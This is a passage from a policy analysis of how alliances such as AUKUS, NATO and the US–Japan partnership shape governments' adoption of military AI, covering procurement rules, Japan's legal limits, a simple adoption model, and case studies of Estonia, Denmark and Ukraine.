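At the late-2025 exercise on Australia's east coast, more than 200 military staff, scientists and industry representatives tested around 30 capabilities, and companies modified their products during it to suit their partners. The Royal Navy also took data-sharing work to the Coalition Warrior Interoperability Exercise, a NATO event in Poland. A British official may therefore find both AUKUS and NATO formats in the same procurement file.

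Singsit's *AUKUS partners test autonomous maritime systems off California* (2026) reports that the October 2026 exercise off southern California tested crewed and autonomous systems together. Newsroom America's *UK Defence Firms Showcase Underwater Tech at AUKUS Maritime Big Play* (2026), a reprinted British government release, describes two of the products. SEA showed a tool that predicts how well underwater communications will work in given sea conditions. DAS showed software that lets underwater vehicles divide tasks among themselves, with less direction from a command system, when communications are poor or jammed.

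The DAS software weakens the case for common control software. The longer vehicles can work out of contact, the less any control program can direct them during a mission, and the more the three navies have to agree on before launch. A common program would still help with planning, but it wouldn't settle what an Australian vehicle carrying a British payload may do on its own.

### "A solution in search of a problem"

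Critics see a lot of activity but little equipment. The United States Studies Centre reports a growing view among experts and industry that Pillar II is a "solution in search of a problem" and that its agenda is too broad to deliver the quick wins its founders promised. Pillar II has eight workstreams, six for technologies and two for ways of working. Some current and former officials want the partners to narrow these to one project or mission, at least for a while.

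The brief takes a milder view and credits the governments with aligning their export controls, procurement rules and certification, which seldom makes news but has to happen before companies can work together. It proposes that AUKUS start from operational needs, such as large numbers of cheap drones to offset China's numerical advantage.

The governments answered in May 2026 with the signature project on undersea payloads. The Australian Department of Defence presented it as a sign of Pillar II's "maturity and momentum". The project addresses the complaint about focus, because the partners picked one kind of equipment and set a date for the first deliveries. Whether it addresses the complaint about results will depend on those deliveries. Choosing payloads also eases the pressure on each navy, which can keep its own vehicles as long as the payloads fit and work with the partners' systems.

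The brief also suggests linking Pillar II with US Indo-Pacific Command's Joint Fires Network, which would increase the pressure. The network uses AI to combine battlefield data and support decisions, including targeting, and Australia and Britain have already seen it demonstrated in an exercise. The brief argues that a common picture of the battlefield would leave each ally in control of its policy choices. That is a fair point about whether to join a fight, but it is less convincing about software, because an American programme office would decide how the network develops and allies would have to keep up.

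### Keeping up with the Americans in Tokyo

Japan is not a member of AUKUS, but it has joined some of the trials. In the summer of 2025, Japan and the three members tested a secure link for launching a drone from thousands of kilometres away, and the drone collected targeting data for all four countries. They also worked on using sound to send tasks to a large underwater vehicle. Most alliance requests to Tokyo, though, come directly from Washington.

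Japan's Defence Ministry has described the pressure to keep pace with American forces more openly than most governments do. In September 2026 it published lessons from the US-Israeli war with Iran, in which American forces used AI to choose targets and means of attack. Jiji Press' *Japan Defense Ministry Stresses Importance of AI Use* (2026) reports the ministry concluded that the Self-Defense Forces, Japan's military, must not fall behind the US in the speed of decision-making. An official warned that cooperation would be difficult if they did. The ministry intends to reflect this conclusion in the revision of Japan's three main security documents, due by the end of the year.

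This is almost purely interoperability pressure, since the official was worried about losing touch with an ally. It does not specify a product or how fast is fast enough. The Defense Science and Technology Board, which advises the ministry, had made a similar argument in April. Its report *指揮統制支援と無人アセットへのAI活用推進* (2026) cites the American shift to missions that assume AI as a reason for Japan to speed up, though the report is not ministry policy.

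In August, Nikkei reported that Japan was considering two American systems, Palantir's Maven and Anduril's Lattice, for command and control, where the Self-Defense Forces then used no AI. 俄罗斯卫星通讯社's *日媒：日本考虑在自卫队中使用美国AI系统* (2026), a summary by Russia's state news agency, cites a ministry official as saying that a Japanese AI model would sit above the American systems and assign them tasks. The government also hoped to replace the American systems with Japanese ones later, to reduce the risk of foreign companies obtaining secret data. しんぶん赤旗's *「敵基地攻撃」にＡＩ活用* (2026), in the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper, also treats American AI as the likely choice because of the weight given to coordination with US forces.

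### Command links and the board that sets them

The two militaries keep separate chains of command, so their software has to connect at particular points, which are still changing. In 2024 Washington announced that it would turn US Forces Japan into a joint headquarters to match Japan's new joint command, and the first additional staff arrived in August 2025. CSIS's *Deepening Strategic Alignment* welcomes the reform but notes that the new headquarters' authority relative to Indo-Pacific Command in Hawaii is still unclear. For a Japanese official buying a decision support system, that authority affects which American headquarters the system must exchange plans with, and how quickly.

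The Interoperability Management Board handles the technical side. American and Japanese officials have run it since the 1980s and chair it jointly. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *Where's the Remote?* (2025) compares its work to making a universal remote for a house full of devices. At its October 2025 session in Hawaii, the board worked on encryption, tactical data links and space systems. It also noted Japan's integration with the American network for partner forces and its move to "zero trust", a security model in which a network checks every user and device instead of trusting those already inside.

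The board's decisions affect any AI system that Japan might buy, even though the command didn't list AI among the session's main topics. Software that can't handle the agreed encryption can't receive American tracks. An official should therefore read the board's current standards before comparing vendors. The next session was due in Japan in April 2026.

A delegation from Japan's Joint Staff also visited Hanscom Air Force Base in Massachusetts on 3 June 2025 to study the US Air Force's battle network, which connects sensors, weapons and supply systems. "We came to observe and learn," Captain Daigo Tsubokura said through a translator (Blumenstein, 2025, *U.S., Japan committed to integration of C3BM capabilities*). The American hosts covered cybersecurity, software development and future foreign military sales, the route by which Washington sells equipment to other governments. The visit committed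 Japan to nothing, but after a day learning how the American network works, the staff may well describe its own needs in American terms when it next writes a requirement.

### The cloud commitment

In its fact sheet on President Trump's meeting with Prime Minister Takaichi in Washington on 19 March 2026, the White House welcomed Japan's commitment to develop "a secure and sovereign cloud platform for government data". The stated purpose was to improve information sharing, planning and coordination between the two countries. The commitment is listed among the defence items, beside missile production, so it concerns more than office computing.

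Crowell & Moring's *Japan's Sovereign Cloud Commitment at the U.S.-Japan Summit* (2026), an analysis by an American law firm, explains that few Japanese cloud services meet the security levels that the US government requires for its own regulated data. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) approves cloud services for US government use at levels that include Moderate and High, and the Pentagon adds its own Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide.

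| Type of US data | What the cloud service needs, according to Crowell & Moring |
|---|---|
| Sensitive but unclassified, or under export control | FedRAMP Moderate or High |
| Classified | FedRAMP High and authorisation under the Pentagon's guide |

Only a few American companies hold the approvals for classified data, and getting any of these approvals is expensive and often requires a US government sponsor. Japan's own scheme for approving government cloud services has about 96 on its register, but it was not designed for secret military data.

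Crowell & Moring advises companies that could profit from this gap, and it is accordingly optimistic about the openings for American providers. The gap still looks real, since the two governments had already agreed in October 2025 to set up a working group on cloud security standards. Japan could close it by helping Japanese firms qualify, hiring an American provider to run a cloud in Japan, or persuading Washington to recognise a Japanese standard as equivalent. Australia hired an American provider, Amazon Web Services, which is building the country's Top Secret cloud in a partnership worth at least A$2 billion over a decade.

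The governments have not published the platform's classification levels, its timetable, the role of Japanese companies or how it will connect to American systems. The published summit commitment does not require an American cloud, although the security levels favour one.

### What the constitution allows

Japan and the United States could not fight as one force even if their systems were well connected. Article 9 of Japan's constitution renounces war and the use of force as a means of settling international disputes. Japanese governments read it as allowing only the minimum force needed for self-defence. Under a reinterpretation in 2014 and laws passed in 2015, Japan may also use force when an attack on a country with close ties to Japan threatens Japan's survival, provided that no other means are available and Japan uses no more force than necessary. The cabinet decides whether a situation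 qualifies, and normally needs parliament's approval first.

Another long-standing rule affects software more directly. When Japan cannot lawfully use force itself, it also cannot give support that becomes an integral part of another country's use of force. Japanese governments have distinguished sharing general intelligence, which the rule permits, from telling an ally exactly where and when to fire, which it might not permit.

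Suppose an American destroyer is fighting in a conflict that does not threaten Japan's survival, while a Japanese patrol aircraft nearby feeds its detections into a shared operational picture. With older equipment, a Japanese officer would choose what to pass on. Software that merges both countries' data and ranks targets could send the aircraft's detection to the destroyer's weapons without anyone on the Japanese side choosing to share it. Japan therefore needs a way to filter or cut its feed for a particular conflict, and a log of what it sent. An American product may not include either unless Japan asks.

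CSIS reports that the war with Iran has already stirred debate in Japan about when Japanese forces could support American operations. It also calls for more discussion of how the two countries will share information, choose targets and divide the work when Japan uses its new long-range missiles. The law also limits how much faster the ministry can act, because AI may help staff prepare options in minutes but can't shorten the time needed for a cabinet decision or a vote in parliament.

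### Japan's own rules for defence AI

Any system that Japan adopts must also satisfy the Defense Ministry's AI rules, which changed on 27 November 2026. The ministry published its first basic AI policy in July 2024, which The Japan Times (2024) linked to a shortage of recruits and to competition with China and the United States. The Defense AI Vision, which replaced that policy, strengthens the language on the role of humans. The old policy required that "human involvement must be ensured", while under the new one "humans bear ultimate command and responsibility", according to The Straits Times' *Japan Defence Ministry’s new AI vision vows more use, stresses human role* (2026).

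According to 日本時事新聞's *防衛省がAI活用の新指針、5原則の1番目は「判断と責任は人間」* (2026), the Vision requires people to set an AI system's purpose and the limits of its authority, monitor what it does, and be able to step in. Users must also train against automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's suggestion too readily. The ministry repeats that Japan does not intend to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons that operate without human involvement.

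Other provisions resemble contract terms. The ministry wants to decide for itself when to update, stop or replace a system, and to check that it can take its data elsewhere when a contract ends. It requires tests before use, monitoring during use, new checks after each update, and a way to return to an earlier version. Japan will seek closer AI interoperability with the United States in decision support while keeping the power to make its own decisions. The ministry does not think this independence requires it to buy Japanese products, and will weigh performance, security and continuity of supply.

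The Vision leaves its budget and dates to an implementation plan, which will also have to show where in each mission a person supervises and intervenes. Until that plan exists, an official can use the Vision to reject a contract that locks the ministry in, but not to decide how many seconds an operator should get to check a target.

A separate Japanese guideline from June 2025 covers research and development of equipment that uses AI. Gen Nakatani, then defence minister, cited new ways of warfare and a rapidly shrinking population when he announced it, according to the Ministry of Defense's *Press Conference by Defense Minister Nakatani* (2025). Projects must comply with international and domestic law, keep appropriate human involvement, and fit the Political Declaration on military AI, a non-binding statement that the United States launched in 2023.

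The Japan Times identified two weak points in the guideline: ministry officials screen the ministry's own projects, and the screening depends on how much companies disclose about AI they regard as their intellectual property. The guideline deals with research and development, so a finished American product might not go through the same screening, even though Japan would have had less say in how it was built.

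### Who specifies, who pays and who can decline

| | AUKUS Pillar II | US–Japan alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the specification | The partners together, with much of it coming from whoever supplies the trial software | Washington for its cloud security levels; a joint board for data links and encryption |
| Who pays | Each government, for its own forces and firms | Japan, for its own systems |
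| How easily a member can decline | Easily for a single trial, less easily once its vehicles rely on shared software | Fairly easily for a product, hardly at all for a security level |

AUKUS partners have more say than Japan because they build some of the software together. Australian scientists can argue about a submarine-hunting algorithm while it is still in development, whereas a Japanese cloud company has to follow FedRAMP rules that are already written. But the partnership is not fully equal, because Project Convergence is an American exercise and an American laboratory made the plans to distribute the plug-in more widely.

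In both alliances, each country funds its own companies and programs. Britain funded the two British firms at San Diego, and Australia paid A$6.2 million to three Australian-based companies after an AUKUS innovation challenge, according to Australian Defence Magazine's *AUKUS Pillar 2 Challenge winners announced* (2026). The larger sums go on equipment. The Defence Ministers say Australia plans to spend up to A$5.8 billion over a decade on autonomous and uncrewed undersea warfare, including the Ghost Sharks. Japan's Defence Ministry lists AI first among the nine priorities in its fiscal 2027 budget request.

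A government that pays for its own equipment can in principle buy something else. An AUKUS partner that skips a trial loses some influence over the software and may have to adapt to it later, and its absence will be obvious among three members. Japan could turn down Maven and still exchange tracks with American forces over existing links. If it turned down the American cloud security levels, it would lose access to the data they protect, whichever AI product it chose.

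The best time for Australian and British officials to object is while the autonomy baseline and the control software are still drafts. Japanese officials have more room in the implementation plan, which the ministry has yet to write. The plan could require every supplier, American or Japanese, to support a legal filter on outgoing data and a tested way to leave the contract.

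## Judging whether the alliance caused the adoption

A ministry that wants a new AI system has good reason to cite interoperability with allies in its request, because interoperability sounds like an obligation and is hard to check. The ministry may want the system because it is short of staff officers, because its country borders Russia, or because a domestic company makes it. An official reviewing the purchase needs a way to separate these reasons.

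### The adoption inequality

Suppose a state weighs three things. Its own benefit, s, is what the system would be worth if no ally used it. The cost, c, covers the price, the training and the political risk of depending on a supplier. The alliance benefit is k·m, where m is the share of allied forces already using the system, from 0 to 1, and k is what the state would gain from compatibility if all of them used it. The state adopts when

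s + k·m > c

The alliance caused the adoption only if s is less than c and k·m makes up the difference. If s already exceeds c, the state would have bought the system anyway, even if the minister cites allies as the reason when addressing parliament.

Officials make both kinds of argument, sometimes at the same event. ASPI's *Ukraine shows AI changing how coalitions fight* describes a panel in Sydney in December 2025 where the NATO official Marco Criscuolo argued that an alliance can't coordinate several militaries in real time without AI, which is a claim about k·m. At the same panel, Airis Rikveilis, national security adviser to Latvia's prime minister, spoke of the "asymmetric advantages" that technology gives small states. That is mostly a claim about s.

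Suppose a decision support system costs c = 10 and is worth s = 4 to a small state on its own, and full compatibility with its allies would add k = 12. If no ally uses the system, the state declines because 4 is less than 10. If a quarter of allied forces use it, the total benefit is 4 + 3 = 7, which is still too little. At half, the benefit only equals the cost, so the state adopts once more than half of allied forces have. The general threshold is m = (c − s)/k, here 6/12. If k were only 5, the state would never adopt, because even full use by its allies would bring the benefit to only 9.

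### Why adoption stalls or tips

Suppose every member of an alliance has the same numbers as this small state. If 45 per cent of forces use the system, the total for a member that has not adopted it is 9.4, and nobody else adopts it. If 55 per cent use it, the total is 10.6, and everybody adopts it. Telephones spread in a similar way, since each new owner makes a telephone more useful to the others. Economists call this a network effect.

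Real alliance members differ in how much they need a system for their own use. In another invented alliance, four groups of countries each have a quarter of the forces, with c = 10 and k = 12 as before.

| Group | Own benefit s | Share already using the system | s + 12m | Buys? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 0 | 11 | Yes |
| B | 8 | 1/4 | 11 | Yes |
| C | 5 | 1/2 | 11 | Yes |
| D | 2 | 3/4 | 11 | Yes |

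All four groups end up with the system, although only group A would have bought it alone. If group B's own benefit were 6 instead of 8, perhaps because it had just upgraded its old software, its total would drop to 9 and it wouldn't buy. The totals for C and D would then be only 8 and 5, so they would stay out too, and adoption would stop at a quarter of the forces.

The alliance benefit k is 12 in both versions. Someone who saw only the purchases would probably infer strong alliance pressure in one version and none in the other. The number of allies that have bought a system is therefore a poor measure of how hard the alliance pushed them.

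Adoption can also be reversed. Some of the cost recurs, as it will for Poland when its five-year Maven contract ends, and the same inequality then applies to the decision to continue. If a few large members stop using the system, m falls and others may follow.

### What the inequality leaves out

The share m counts all allied forces equally, but a state cares most about the forces it expects to fight beside. Britain leads the NATO battlegroup in Estonia and has committed a high-readiness brigade to the country's defence, so a British purchase would probably influence Estonia more than a larger Spanish one.

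The inequality also assumes that a state must either buy the common system or have nothing. A state can often buy a different product that exchanges data with its allies' systems, and so get part of k·m at another price. For such a state, only the extra value of having the same product as its allies counts towards buying the common system.

Allies can also change s. An army that sees an ally's drone work well on exercise may raise its estimate of what a drone would do for its own troops. This is learning rather than interoperability pressure, because the army would want the drone even if the two never fought together.

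Finally, the inequality concerns whether a state adopts, but the alliance may affect only when it adopts or which product it picks. Poland signed for Maven 20 months after NATO did, but it might still have bought another decision support system if NATO had never acquired Maven, in which case the alliance influenced Poland's choice of supplier but did not cause the adoption.

### Signs to look for

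No ministry publishes its values for s, k and c, and most have probably never estimated them. An official has to infer the cause from the record.

| What to check | Points to the alliance | Points to the state's own needs |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The ministry first asks for the system after an allied decision | The requirement is older than the allied decision |
| Specification | It copies an ally's product or data formats | It describes national sensors, terrain or staffing |
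| Payment | Allies or a common fund cover part of the cost | The ministry cuts another national programme to pay |
| Statements before the purchase | Planners name an allied system they must connect to | Allies appear only in the final announcement |

Each sign can mislead. Two countries may buy within months of each other because both reacted to the same war. A ministry may copy an ally's specification because that is less work than writing one. Payment is a weak sign when many allies already use the system, since a state may spend its own money just to match them, but a much better one when hardly any do.

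Statements made before the purchase are the most useful evidence, especially those from planners who didn't yet know which supplier would win. But officials who know that citing interoperability wins funding will mention it early, so several signs that agree are stronger evidence than an early statement alone.

### Estonia

In 2023 Estonia's defence leadership said it wanted to keep up with AI partly because its forces had to stay interoperable with allies that were embracing it. Officials stated this motive before any large purchase.

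Yet the armed forces did little about it. Estonia expected Russia to rebuild most of its lost strength by the end of the decade and was trying to fit ten years of rearmament into about four, so it put armour, firepower and ammunition first. It had no defence AI policy. The ministry spent €7.8 million on all research and development that year, out of a defence budget of about €1.1 billion. In the inequality, the alliance benefit was positive but smaller than the gap between s and c.

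Allies affected what Estonian planners noticed. Planners looked mainly at mature technology that key allies already used, and British troops who brought uncrewed ground vehicles to exercises showed Estonian officers how fast the field was moving. But Estonian conscripts and reservists with IT backgrounds started KOLT, the forces' own situational awareness software, in 2014–15, several years before NATO had an AI strategy.

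Since then, Estonia has shifted €500 million from armoured vehicles to drones, according to *Estonia’s drone gamble is rewriting NATO’s frontline defense*, an opinion piece in The Jerusalem Post. Euronews' *Estonia bets on cheap, smart drones to deter a much bigger neighbour* (2026) gives the purpose in its title. ERR's *FT* (2026), a summary by Estonia's public broadcaster of a Financial Times report, adds that Estonia is moving forces closer to the Russian border and building up long-range strike weapons.

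The payment sign is fairly clear here because Estonia gave up armoured vehicles to buy the drones. But many drones carry little or no AI, so the €500 million does not measure AI spending.

Estonia's AI work with an ally has so far had less backing. On 30 June 2026 the Estonian Defence Forces, Finland's defence ministry and NestAI, a European defence AI laboratory, signed a letter of intent on joint development and training. It contains no financial commitments, according to the Finnish Defence Forces' *Finland and Estonia Launch Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development* (2026). On this evidence, the Russian threat explains most of Estonia's recent adoption, and allies have had more influence on which partners and technologies it considers.

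### Denmark

In 2022 the Danish government's security policy analysts warned that the country's forces needed a technological boost to remain relevant to their strongest allies. By early 2024 the forces were building a common data environment, partly to meet demands from NATO, the United States and Britain.

Denmark also had its own reasons to adopt military AI. Its ships and aircraft collected large amounts of data that rarely went beyond the crew. A small force has to watch the seas around Greenland and the Faroe Islands. The army already used SitaWare, a battle management system from the Danish company Systematic, but the armed forces had not bought its AI add-on.

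If Denmark mainly wanted to match its allies, it should have bought what they bought, and for a while it seemed that it might. Danish forces tested Palantir's software for two months in 2025, according to *Forsvaret annullerer udbud om at levere ny krigssoftware* (2026), in the Danish tabloid B.T. Egeris (2026), in *Midt i Grønland-kaoset forhandlet det danske forsvaret med Palantir*, reports that the forces negotiated with Palantir at the height of the crisis over American designs on Greenland. In August 2026 Palantir was still competing with two Danish firms, Netcompany and Systematic, for a central defence system worth billions of kroner, according to Computerworld's *Stort milliardopgør spidser til* (2026).

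In late October the newspaper Berlingske reported, from anonymous sources, that Palantir was no longer being considered. The forces had asked Systematic, Terma and Netcompany to bid, all of which had systems similar to Palantir's. By 7 December the forces had cancelled that tender as well. B.T. quotes the chief of defence, Michael Hyldgaard, as saying that the forces needed several companies to work closely with their own AI centre and that the bids had different strengths. The centre, which opened on 31 August, will now lead the development. *Nyt AI-center skal øge dansk kampkraft* (Hahn-Nissen, 2026) lists faster decisions and better use of data among the centre's aims.

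The evidence is mixed. Denmark tested Palantir's software in the year that NATO bought Maven, which is consistent with alliance pressure, although the test could have come before or after NATO's contract in March. Denmark still wants the kind of software its allies have, but it has turned down the product that NATO and the Americans use, which is harder to explain by alliance pressure. That pressure probably strengthened Denmark's interest in decision support but was too weak to determine which system it would get.

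The Greenland dispute probably also raised c, the cost side, by making dependence on an American company harder to defend. This is an inference, since Hyldgaard's explanation covers only the Danish tender, but it fits a wider pattern. Siebold, Loeve and colleagues (2026), in *Europe hunts for Palantir alternatives as militaries seek to limit US dependence*, found European defence ministries seeking to rely less on American technology. When the leading ally is a source of worry, the political harm to a government from buying its software can outweigh the gain in compatibility.

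### Ukraine's Delta

Ukraine is a useful comparison because it has adopted a great deal of military AI with little alliance pressure. It is not a NATO member. In the years after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, Ukrainian volunteers began to build Delta, which puts reports of enemy positions on a shared map. No allied army was using Delta at the time. With m close to zero, the inequality reduces to s > c, and s was very large for a country under attack.

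*Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), a report from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, describes the same motive in Ukraine's drone programme. Ukraine had an "existential need" for cheap drones because it was short of tanks and artillery. Russian jamming then cut the links between drones and their pilots, so Ukraine turned to AI that can carry out part of an attack without a pilot.

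The alliance still had some influence on Delta. Its developers built it to NATO standards because Ukraine wanted to work with NATO forces and eventually join the alliance. Donations from partners also lowered the cost of Ukraine's war effort as a whole. But these facts help explain Delta's data formats much better than they explain why it was built.

Delta shows that a strong national need is enough for adoption, but not how much k·m matters to a country at peace. For a country like Denmark, the national benefit may be close to the cost, so a modest alliance benefit could decide whether it adopts.

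### Rival explanations

A country may adopt military AI because it fears the same rivals as the United States, even if it has no need to connect its systems. Goussac and Boulanin put competition between the United States and China first among the pressures for faster adoption. From 2015 Washington argued that it and its allies needed AI to keep their edge over Russia and China, and France, Britain and Canada later published military AI strategies of their own. Those strategies could reflect a shared fear of Russia and China rather than alliance pressure, even though they followed the American argument.

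Threat can also either slow or speed adoption. In 2023 it made AI a lower priority for Estonia, because shells and armour were more urgent, but it later helped to shift money towards drones. Threat also raises k, because compatibility matters more to a country that expects to fight beside its allies soon. This makes threat the hardest explanation to separate from the alliance.

Lessons from Ukraine explain the turn to cheap drones well. They also explain the letter of intent on AI and defence data that Denmark and Kyiv agreed in November 2026 (Singsit, 2026, *Ukraine, Denmark agree on defence AI cooperation, Avengers Labs access*). It gives Denmark access to a Ukrainian platform with millions of battlefield images and other data for training AI, so a NATO member is learning from a country outside the alliance.

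The war in Ukraine is a weaker explanation for Denmark's wish for better data systems, because the Danish chief of defence was already calling for servers before fighter jets, ships and tanks in 2021, a year before Russia's full-scale invasion. The war's lessons are also less certain than their popularity suggests. In 2023 a senior Estonian officer complained of having too little first-hand data from Ukraine to draw any lessons, and Goussac and Boulanin caution that a lack of precise information makes it hard to judge AI's effect in recent wars.

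**Staff shortages.** Estonian officers hoped that AI would reduce losses and make up for a shortage of people in jobs such as staff work. Japan's defence ministry also cites a shrinking population. This reason belongs entirely to s, and an official can check it by asking whether the business case counts the posts or hours the system would save. It can't have been decisive on its own in Estonia, because the shortage already existed in 2023, when the forces gave AI a low priority.

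**Industry lobbying.** Goussac and Boulanin write that companies have echoed and amplified governments' talk of urgency. Palantir and Anduril, for example, told a British parliamentary committee that the AI industry measures product timelines in weeks or months. Brommersma and Cadwalladr (2026) report in *‘A new kind of power’* that Palantir has €1.4 billion of contracts in Europe, although doubts about the company are growing.

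Estonian firms were ahead of the Estonian military on AI. In September 2026 the Defence Forces signed a three-year agreement with Archangel, a defence investment fund, to connect military requirements with technology companies and investors (Singsit, 2026, *Estonian military, Archangel sign three-year defence pact*). The agreement gives industry a closer view of what the military wants, and perhaps more influence over it.

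Lobbying seems to explain which companies get a hearing better than it explains whether a state adopts AI. Estonia's ministry had an informal rule that funding a company's research did not commit it to buying the result, and in Denmark three domestic firms with suitable products lost the tender. But suppliers can also use interoperability as a sales argument, so an official should find out whether the military planners or the supplier first put it in the file.

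### Academic evidence on the alliance effect

No published study appears to isolate the effect of alliance membership on military AI adoption. Lin-Greenberg offers a theory but does not test it. Goussac and Boulanin draw on policy documents, earlier research, interviews and a workshop to identify pressures, but they do not measure how much each contributes. Research on individual countries relies heavily on officials' stated motives, and officials have an incentive to mention allies.

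Differences in adoption among members show that the alliance can't be the whole explanation. ICDS (2026), a brief from the International Centre for Defence and Security in Tallinn, describes adoption among European NATO members as uneven, even though they face many of the same requests.

A proper test would compare countries with similar threats, budgets and industries, some inside an alliance and some outside it. A researcher could also compare Finland's and Sweden's purchases before and after they joined NATO in 2023 and 2024, but Russia's invasion of Ukraine led both countries to join and also raised their defence spending. A jump in AI purchases after they joined could come from the war, the alliance or both.

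A researcher could also compare each member's procurement plans from before NATO bought Maven in March 2025 with its later plans, to see whether they moved towards Maven. That would show whether the purchase changed members' choice of product, but not whether they would have adopted AI without the alliance. The comparison would also require plans that many ministries keep secret.

A ministry can run a rougher test on its own purchase by asking its planners, before it invites suppliers, to estimate the system's value assuming no ally will ever use it. If the purchase still looks worthwhile, the ministry should justify it on national grounds and compare all suitable products. If it doesn't, the planners should write down which allied forces the system must work with, what data they need to exchange, and whether a cheaper connection would do the same job.

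## Choosing how to connect to an ally's AI system

Once planners have listed the allied forces a system must work with and the data it must exchange, they can compare ways of connecting. A country can use the same system as its ally. It can run a national system that exchanges data through an open standard, a published format that any company may build into its products. It can install a translation gateway, which converts messages between two incompatible systems. Or it can post liaison officers, who read the ally's screen and pass on the relevant information.

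### What each connection involves

Suppose a brigade from a small army serves under an allied division that plans with an American decision support system. The brigade's government could choose any of the four options.

| Connection | Data that passes | Who can read and change the code | Export law | Who can cut off access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common system | Whatever the users load, including raw data | The supplier; users can usually only add applications | The supplier's country's | The supplier or its government |
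| National system with an open standard | What the format has room for | The country and its own supplier | Its own, plus that of any foreign component | An ally can stop sending data but can't stop the software |
| Translation gateway | What both formats can express | Whoever builds the gateway; each side keeps its own system closed | The builder's country's, plus the ally's if it controls the interface documents | Either side, on purpose or through an update |
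| Liaison staff | What an officer may see and has time to report | The host country only | The host's limits on showing secrets to foreigners | The host, by withdrawing a clearance |

American export law applies more widely than the table shows. Under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), a government needs US approval before passing controlled weapons, military software or technical data to another country. One controlled component can make a whole European product subject to this rule. Since September 2024, approved users in Australia and the United Kingdom have been able to exchange many such items with the United States without a licence, but Japan has no similar exemption.

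With the common system, the brigade sees the same map as the division at the same moment, but the brigade's government has to accept the supplier's timetable for updates. NATO's staff have built dozens of applications on Maven, though this doesn't let them inspect or repair the platform underneath.

A national system gives a country more freedom, because it can rewrite the software whenever it likes as long as its messages stay in the agreed format. France's Arcadia, for example, has worked in a NATO exercise. But the system can't share information that has no field in the format, and governments can take years to agree on a new field.

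Gateways cause subtler problems. If the division's system scores each detection from 0 to 100 and the brigade's system has only "suspected" and "confirmed", someone has to choose a cutoff, such as 80, for "confirmed". The brigade's officers then see a 79 as suspected and an 81 as confirmed, without knowing that the scores were almost the same. An update to either system can also break the conversion. However, a gateway is a convenient place for a legal filter like the one Japan would need on its outgoing data.

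Liaison officers can work without the allies sharing software, and they can explain things that data formats have no field for, such as a commander's doubts about a report. But they are slow. A drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour covers six kilometres in the two minutes an officer might take to relay its position. Liaison officers are still worth keeping alongside a faster connection. *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026), an Atlantic Council report, recommends that NATO maintain the ability to send information over "rehearsed secondary systems".

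### Tracks, raw returns and Delta

The choice of format matters most for sensor data. NATO's Link 16 carries friendly positions and target tracks. A radar's computer turns echoes, which operators call plots, into a track only after confirming that they come from a real object. According to *NATO's digital arsenal*, an article from the European Council on Foreign Relations, raw data would have overwhelmed the computers of the 1990s, so each system had to confirm its own targets before sharing them. The radio channel is also too narrow for raw returns. Echoes that a radar can't confirm never reach the network, even if another radar has detected something in the same place.

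An invented example shows how damaging this can be. Two allied radars watch the same patch of sky for a small drone. On each scan, each radar has a 50 per cent chance of detecting the drone if it is there, and a 10 per cent chance of a false return from birds or rain if it is not.

Suppose each radar must confirm the drone on its own by detecting it on at least three of four scans, and one confirmed track is enough to raise the alarm. A single radar confirms the drone with probability 5/16, or 31 per cent, and at least one of the two does so with probability 1 − (11/16)², or 53 per cent. Now suppose the radars pool their returns and raise the alarm after four returns out of a possible eight. Of the 256 equally likely patterns of hits and misses, 163 contain at least four hits, so the probability of an alarm is 64 per cent.

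| Rule over four scans | Chance of detecting a real drone | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One radar, 3 of 4 | 31% | 0.37% |
| Either of two radars, each 3 of 4 | 53% | 0.74% |
| Both radars pooled, 4 of 8 | 64% | 0.50% |

Pooling the two radars' returns finds more drones and raises fewer false alarms. Most of the gain comes from cases in which each radar detects the drone exactly twice, which happen 14 per cent of the time. Neither radar can confirm the drone alone, so both discard their returns, but the four returns together are enough. Pooling does worse when one radar detects the drone three times and the other never does, but that happens only 3 per cent of the time.

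The figures assume that the radars' errors are independent, but a jammer or a rainstorm could blind both at once. They also assume that the ally's radar is as good as one's own. If it gives false returns 30 per cent of the time instead of 10, the pooled false-alarm rate rises from 0.50 to about 4.9 per cent, compared with 0.37 per cent for the good radar alone. An official therefore needs to know the error rate of the ally's sensor before agreeing to pool, and the ally may keep it secret.

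Pooling doesn't always require the most sensitive data. The rule in the example needs only the time and position of each return, not the full radar signal. But an ally that collected these times and positions for long enough could work out how often the radar misses a target.

Delta, Ukraine's command system, already combines sources in this way. According to ECFR, it takes in drone footage, radar returns and intercepted signals from every branch of the armed forces, whoever made the equipment, and uses large data centres to find patterns that no single sensor could reveal. ECFR credits Delta with a large part of Ukraine's battlefield progress in 2026. Other commentators credit particular drones, and ECFR offers no measurement that separates the two effects. Delta shows that the technology works on a wide front, but it joins the services of one country, under one government and one secrecy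 law. That is easier than connecting an alliance, so Delta's success doesn't show that 32 governments would share their data through such a system.

### When someone else controls the code

The United States offers its allies a common software base for drones called the Government Reference Architecture (GRA). On paper, it is open-source and runs on any manufacturer's aircraft, so an operator could add a new sensor or algorithm without buying a new drone. But the US Air Force manages integration, updates and distribution, and developers at two European drone makers told ECFR that they cannot see the source code of substantial parts. An army that adopted GRA as delivered could not check everything the software does on its aircraft or adapt it freely. Parts of GRA also fall under US arms export rules (ITAR), which could complicate exports of European drones built around it and cooperation with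 countries outside NATO.

The complaint comes from only two companies, and both may compete with American suppliers, but a ministry can easily check it before signing. It can ask for a list of the modules whose source code it will receive, a list of the modules under ITAR, and a demonstration that its own engineers can build a working version from the code they hold. The demonstration matters because the code a ministry receives may not match the software it runs. Britain ran a centre for years to inspect the source code of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, but the centre's oversight board reported in 2018 that inspectors could not confirm that the code they read matched the software in the networks.

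Britain and France supplied Ukraine with Storm Shadow, a cruise missile known in France as SCALP. Ukraine could not at first fire it at targets inside Russia's internationally recognised territory because, ECFR explains, the mission-planning software and data came under US arms export rules (ITAR), so Washington had to approve even though the missiles were British and French. An official who buys a European system should therefore ask where its data and planning tools come from, as well as its hardware.

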